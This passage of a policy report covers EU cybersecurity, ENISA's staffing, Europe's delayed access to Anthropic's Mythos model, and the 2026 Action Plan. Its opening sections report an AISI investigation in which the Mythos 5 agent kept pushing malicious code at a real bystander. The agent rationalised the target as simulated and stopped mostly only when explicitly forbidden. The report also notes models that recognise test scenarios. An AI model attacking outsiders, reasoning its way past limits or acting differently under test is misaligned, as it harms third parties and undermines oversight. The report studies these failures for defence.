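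In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI. On long tasks, an agent's software condenses earlier work into a summary that the agent uses as notes. The researchers edited these notes at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating, for instance, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, using simulated internet responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it whether continuing the attack would hurt a real person.

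With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs, which could mean preparing an attack or carrying one out. Lepassaar describes loopholes as overly flexible instructions, but that does not easily explain this result, because the notes identified the target as a bystander and the model could draw the right conclusion when asked.

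He has a partial answer, because the 16 additions supplied facts about the target and did not forbid anything. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, only 3 of 25 runs (12%) continued. A clear limit therefore made a large difference, and it might have made a larger one in the main instructions, where people would normally put it. But a 12% failure rate is still far too high for an agent that can reach a real hospital's systems.

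Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. The bad reasons they catalogued all supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. Training may have rewarded reasoning that led to completed tasks, whether or not it was sound. However, the researchers had no inside information about the training and describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

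Lepassaar could fairly reply that people train the models, so poor human design is still to blame. But that makes his claim much less reassuring. "Poor design" would then include developers being unable to train a model that reliably respects limits, which is a good deal of what worries people who warn about losing control.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six each did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and one of them, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never did. Better training may explain the improvement in Anthropic's newer models, but they were also much more likely to recognise the scenario as a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains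 the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model described the results it was getting as fabricated in its written reasoning.

When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mainly described practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. This supports Lepassaar's practical advice more strongly than his explanation, because an agent without the necessary access cannot do the damage, whatever its training. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it has been tightening network controls and adding live monitoring. A hospital could likewise block an agent's access to systems it does not need, instead of relying on an instruction to stay away from them.

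EU law does not yet deal very well with the risks from AI agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that lawmakers wrote Europe's rules for human operators and static software, while an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can reach while it is running. Article 15 of the AI Act sets the level of security that providers must build into high-risk systems. But an ordinary office agent that reads email and searches files may not count as high-risk, so Article 15 may not apply to it, even if its owner has given it access to everything.

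## Skills, cooperation and Europe's access to advanced AI

Hospitals and software companies need trained people to build AI systems securely and limit what agents can access. Lepassaar has said for years that Europe has too few trained people. He told EU Cyber Direct in about 2021 that the skills gap was "a major concern for both economic development and security". By 2026 he was arguing more broadly that European countries have to protect themselves together.

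### The case for acting together

Lepassaar made this argument most fully in March 2026 on the Eastern Frontline podcast, which a group of members of the European Parliament produces with The Parliament Magazine. He said that European supply chains are so entangled that attackers can use the weakest country to reach the rest, and that "if one of us does not do the homework ...". For example, if a hospital's booking software comes from a small company in another member state, the hospital's own government may have little power over that company.

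Lepassaar also said that Europe is short of 300,000 skilled cybersecurity staff. Estimates like this usually count how many people organisations say they need, which can be far more than the number of jobs they advertise. He said that a hospital's main job is to cure people, so someone else should tell it which security products are worth buying.

Another reason to cooperate is that no government sees every attack. A failed ticketing system may look like a local fault until a neighbouring country reports the same failure. Lepassaar was already unhappy with the EU's incident reporting system in about 2022, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU Cybersecurity chief says incident reporting system not working as intended*.

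National governments remain responsible for their own security, however, and Agence Europe's *Revision of ENISA's mandate in new 'Cybersecurity Act'* reported in April 2026 that some are wary of a stronger ENISA. Lepassaar accepts this limit on the agency's role. On the podcast he called offensive operations a sovereign matter for member states, and he would not name the countries that lag behind, saying he didn't want to get sacked. His best reply to worried governments is that much of ENISA's help is optional. He said the agency had used the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to provide more than a hundred services to nine countries closer to the front line, including test break-ins by private companies. ENISA arranges these tests only when a government asks and the organisation being tested agrees.

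Voluntary cooperation can also stall. The EU's 5G toolbox is a set of measures for protecting mobile networks, including from risky suppliers. In about 2021 Lepassaar praised it for giving governments shared commitments. In 2026 he said that only a handful of governments had carried it out, because replacing equipment takes time and costs private companies a lot of money. This suggests that agreement among governments achieves little if nobody pays for the work.

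### The "losing this game" interview

Lepassaar was much blunter in a January 2026 interview with Politico: "We are not catching up, we're losing this game, and we're losing massively." The fullest wording, quoted here, is in *The European epiphany on cybersecurity*, a post by the Internet Security Alliance, an American industry group, which took it from an Associated Press article.

Florentine reports in *EU must totally rethink cyber defense, chief says* that Lepassaar mentioned attacks on Poland's power grid and more than 5,000 attacks a minute on Germany's central bank. Lepassaar also thought the planned increase in ENISA's staff was too small and wanted entirely new cyber infrastructure at EU level.

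ENISA had just over 100 staff in November 2024 (Euronews, 2024). The increase he criticised was part of the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the draft law that would replace the present Act. The Commission estimated that ENISA's new tasks would cost up to €161.3 million over five years, or about €32 million a year. Neither ISA nor Florentine says how many posts this money would pay for or how many Lepassaar wanted, so his complaint is hard to judge from the interview alone.

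Lepassaar sounded calmer on the podcast two months later. He said that very few attacks succeed and that Europe can be quite proud of that. He also said that the number of attacks is so large that you can learn nothing from it, which is a good reason to ignore the figure for Germany's central bank. He put Europe's overall cybersecurity at 62.65 out of 100 and called this "okay".

The two interviews are compatible if Europe is improving but attackers are improving faster. Lepassaar's figures on speed suggest this. In January he said the time attackers need to exploit a flaw had shrunk from two months to a day, and in March he said it had gone from 30 days to one or two. The starting points don't match, so neither figure is precise, but both times he put the current figure at a day or two. In March he also said that patching takes months. ENISA's November 2026 report supports the claim about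 patching. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) says that 45% of the IT service providers in the report's survey took more than three months to patch critical systems.

As head of the agency, Lepassaar has an interest in a larger budget, but others with less to gain have said similar things. In November 2024 the member states, which help to fund the agency, wanted its growing duties matched by "adequate resources – human, financial and technical". The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, later called for specialist staff and a mandatory workforce plan, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

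The Commission's evaluation of ENISA's work from 2017 to 2023 only partly supports Lepassaar. It found delays and a heavy workload but also concluded that the agency should set clearer priorities and spend less on administration. ENISA also had trouble filling specialist posts, and it recruits from the same small pool of experts as banks and hospitals, so a bigger budget might add fewer experts than he hopes.

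ISA would instead address the staff shortage by cutting duplicate paperwork, which it says would free people for security work. It claims this paperwork takes up between 40% and 70% of cybersecurity budgets, depending on the sector. Companies have their own reasons to want fewer rules, but the Commission partly agrees and expects simpler rules to save businesses up to €15.3 billion over five years. Less paperwork would help a hospital's security team, but the team would still need warnings about flaws found in other countries.

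### From a researcher's report to a patch

If a researcher in Tallinn finds the missing login check in the hospital's booking software in December 2026, she can tell the manufacturer herself or go to a national response team. The team can contact the company for her and help the two of them agree when to publish the details.

The flaw also needs an identification number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. Much of the world relies on an American-backed system for these numbers, and Florentine reports that the EU has launched its own. ENISA can then list the flaw in the European Vulnerability Database, where the hospital's staff can look up the affected versions.

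If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to send a warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours and a final report once a fix is available. The manufacturer is meant to submit these through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA has been building, so that one report reaches both the national response team and ENISA. The national team normally passes the warning to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell its users.

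This duty does not apply to flaws that nobody is exploiting, so many newly found flaws will never go through the platform unless someone reports them voluntarily.

In December 2026 the national teams and the database were operating, and the reporting duty was in force. The platform was due by 11 September, but ENISA still called it "upcoming" that summer, so its status is less clear.

Better reporting can give the manufacturer and the hospital an earlier start, but the manufacturer still has to write the patch and the hospital still has to install it. The shortage of staff matters most at this stage, because a hospital with one overworked IT manager may leave even a clear warning unread for a week.

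### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave it to a small group of mainly American organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Semafor reported that none of them was based in the EU, and that this led to fears that Europe would be left exposed.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. The company then invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up security safeguards, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access.

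The American government then barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA was allowed to use the model only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider said Britain's AI Security Institute had not received 5.1 either, so Anthropic does not seem to have singled out the EU.

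About five months had passed since the launch. Semafor put Chinese open-source models less than a year behind the frontier, so ENISA may have waited through nearly half of Europe's warning time.

These reports rely on Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier and an unnamed ENISA official, and none quotes Lepassaar. His closest comment on the subject came on the podcast, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, when he was discussing foreign technology suppliers in general. He recalled a European service provider asking whether American bosses would be willing to go to jail at home to protect European values. If not, Lepassaar said, "you need to do something about it". Anthropic's response to the American order suggests that the provider was right to ask.

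The episode fits poorly with Lepassaar's call for cooperation, because coordination among European governments could not stop a decision in Washington from cutting everyone off. He could reply that the EU's 27 countries have more bargaining power together than separately. But Britain's institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, so one country did better than the whole EU. Britain already had a government team that specialised in testing such models, which probably helped. If so, the episode supports his call for skilled people more than his call for cooperation.

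### The July 2026 Action Plan

The Commission published its response on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted the restrictions. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains nine key actions, including these:

| Task | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on which European organisations should get access to powerful models, and how | Commission with ENISA | End of 2026 |
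| Secure platform for testing AI in defensive work | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign to speed up the patching of open-source software | ENISA with the Commission, member states and others | Launch by end of 2026 |
| Competition to develop AI that helps fix flaws | Commission with ENISA and the EU's cybersecurity research centre | Launch by end of 2026 |
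| Training modules on using AI for cybersecurity | Commission, member states and industry, under the Cybersecurity Skills Academy | End of 2026 |
| European capacity to evaluate AI models | Commission | 2027 |

The access guidance, which the Commission calls a Blueprint, is supposed to include a plan for what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws a model. That is a sensible lesson from June. But the Blueprint will place no new obligations on AI companies, so Anthropic could still refuse access. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the Commission's overall plan as mostly recommendations.

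The testing platform has a similar limit. It should let a power company see how a model behaves on a simulated network before using it on a real one. But participants must arrange their own access to the model and pay their own costs, so a company that cannot get access to Mythos will not be able to test it there.

The open-source pilot comes closest to addressing the problem Lepassaar describes, that fixing vulnerabilities is slower than finding them. ENISA would match important projects with sponsors, such as governments or banks, that would lend the maintainers skilled people or AI tools. A project like curl, whose maintainers could not keep up with the reports they received, might benefit a lot. But sponsorship is voluntary, so the results will depend on how many organisations offer help.

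ENISA's July paper on frontier AI was an early contribution to the guidance the plan also requires. In September the Commission and ENISA were still working on the Blueprint, and the testing platform was due by the end of the year.

Six of the nine key actions name ENISA, and all six are scheduled for the second half of 2026, but the plan gives the agency no extra staff for them. This supports Lepassaar's complaint about staffing better than any count of attacks does.

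Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that Europe could not rely only on foreign technology for its security. The Commission thinks that building European frontier models would cost hundreds of billions of euros, much of it from private investors. Europe will probably depend on American companies for the best models for years. Open models could partly reduce this dependence, since the American government cannot switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded. But some of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Lepassaar has named China as one of the most active sources of state-backed attacks on Europe.

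### Which skills to teach

Education also appears in ENISA's November 2026 assessment. Kitson says that the agency made five recommendations but lists six points, so two of them probably belong together:

- enforce existing laws strictly
- strengthen the ability to respond in emergencies
- protect critical infrastructure better
- reduce the risks from supply chains and dependence on other countries
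- make citizens more resilient through education and skills
- share intelligence and build a common picture of threats

These are close to what Lepassaar has been saying for years, and they would make sense even if AI had never changed cybersecurity. They do not cover what a security worker should learn about AI.

ENISA's Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts, had gone into more detail a year earlier in a paper that does not represent the agency's official position. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) recommended training security professionals to attack AI systems in exercises, so that they learn where the weak points are. It also proposed including AI in ENISA's next large cyber exercise, creating a simple risk worksheet for small companies, and developing a plan for teaching cybersecurity and AI from primary school to university.

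The panel focused mainly on protecting AI systems, while the Commission's training modules cover using AI to protect other systems. Someone who learns to find software flaws with a model will not necessarily know how to spot poisoned training data in an AI system that reads hospital scans. ENISA could include both skills when it updates the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, its list of security jobs and the abilities each one requires. The panel asked for an update in June 2025, and the Commission assigned it to ENISA 13 months later without setting a deadline.

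AI might also reduce the number of security workers Europe needs. ISA says AI can already do many basic security tasks but also creates a need for better-trained staff. The Commission expects that AI may widen the skills gap. Both could be right if AI takes over routine work, such as sorting alerts, while demand grows for people who can check its results. Beginners often learn the job by doing that routine work, so employers may have to find another way to train them.
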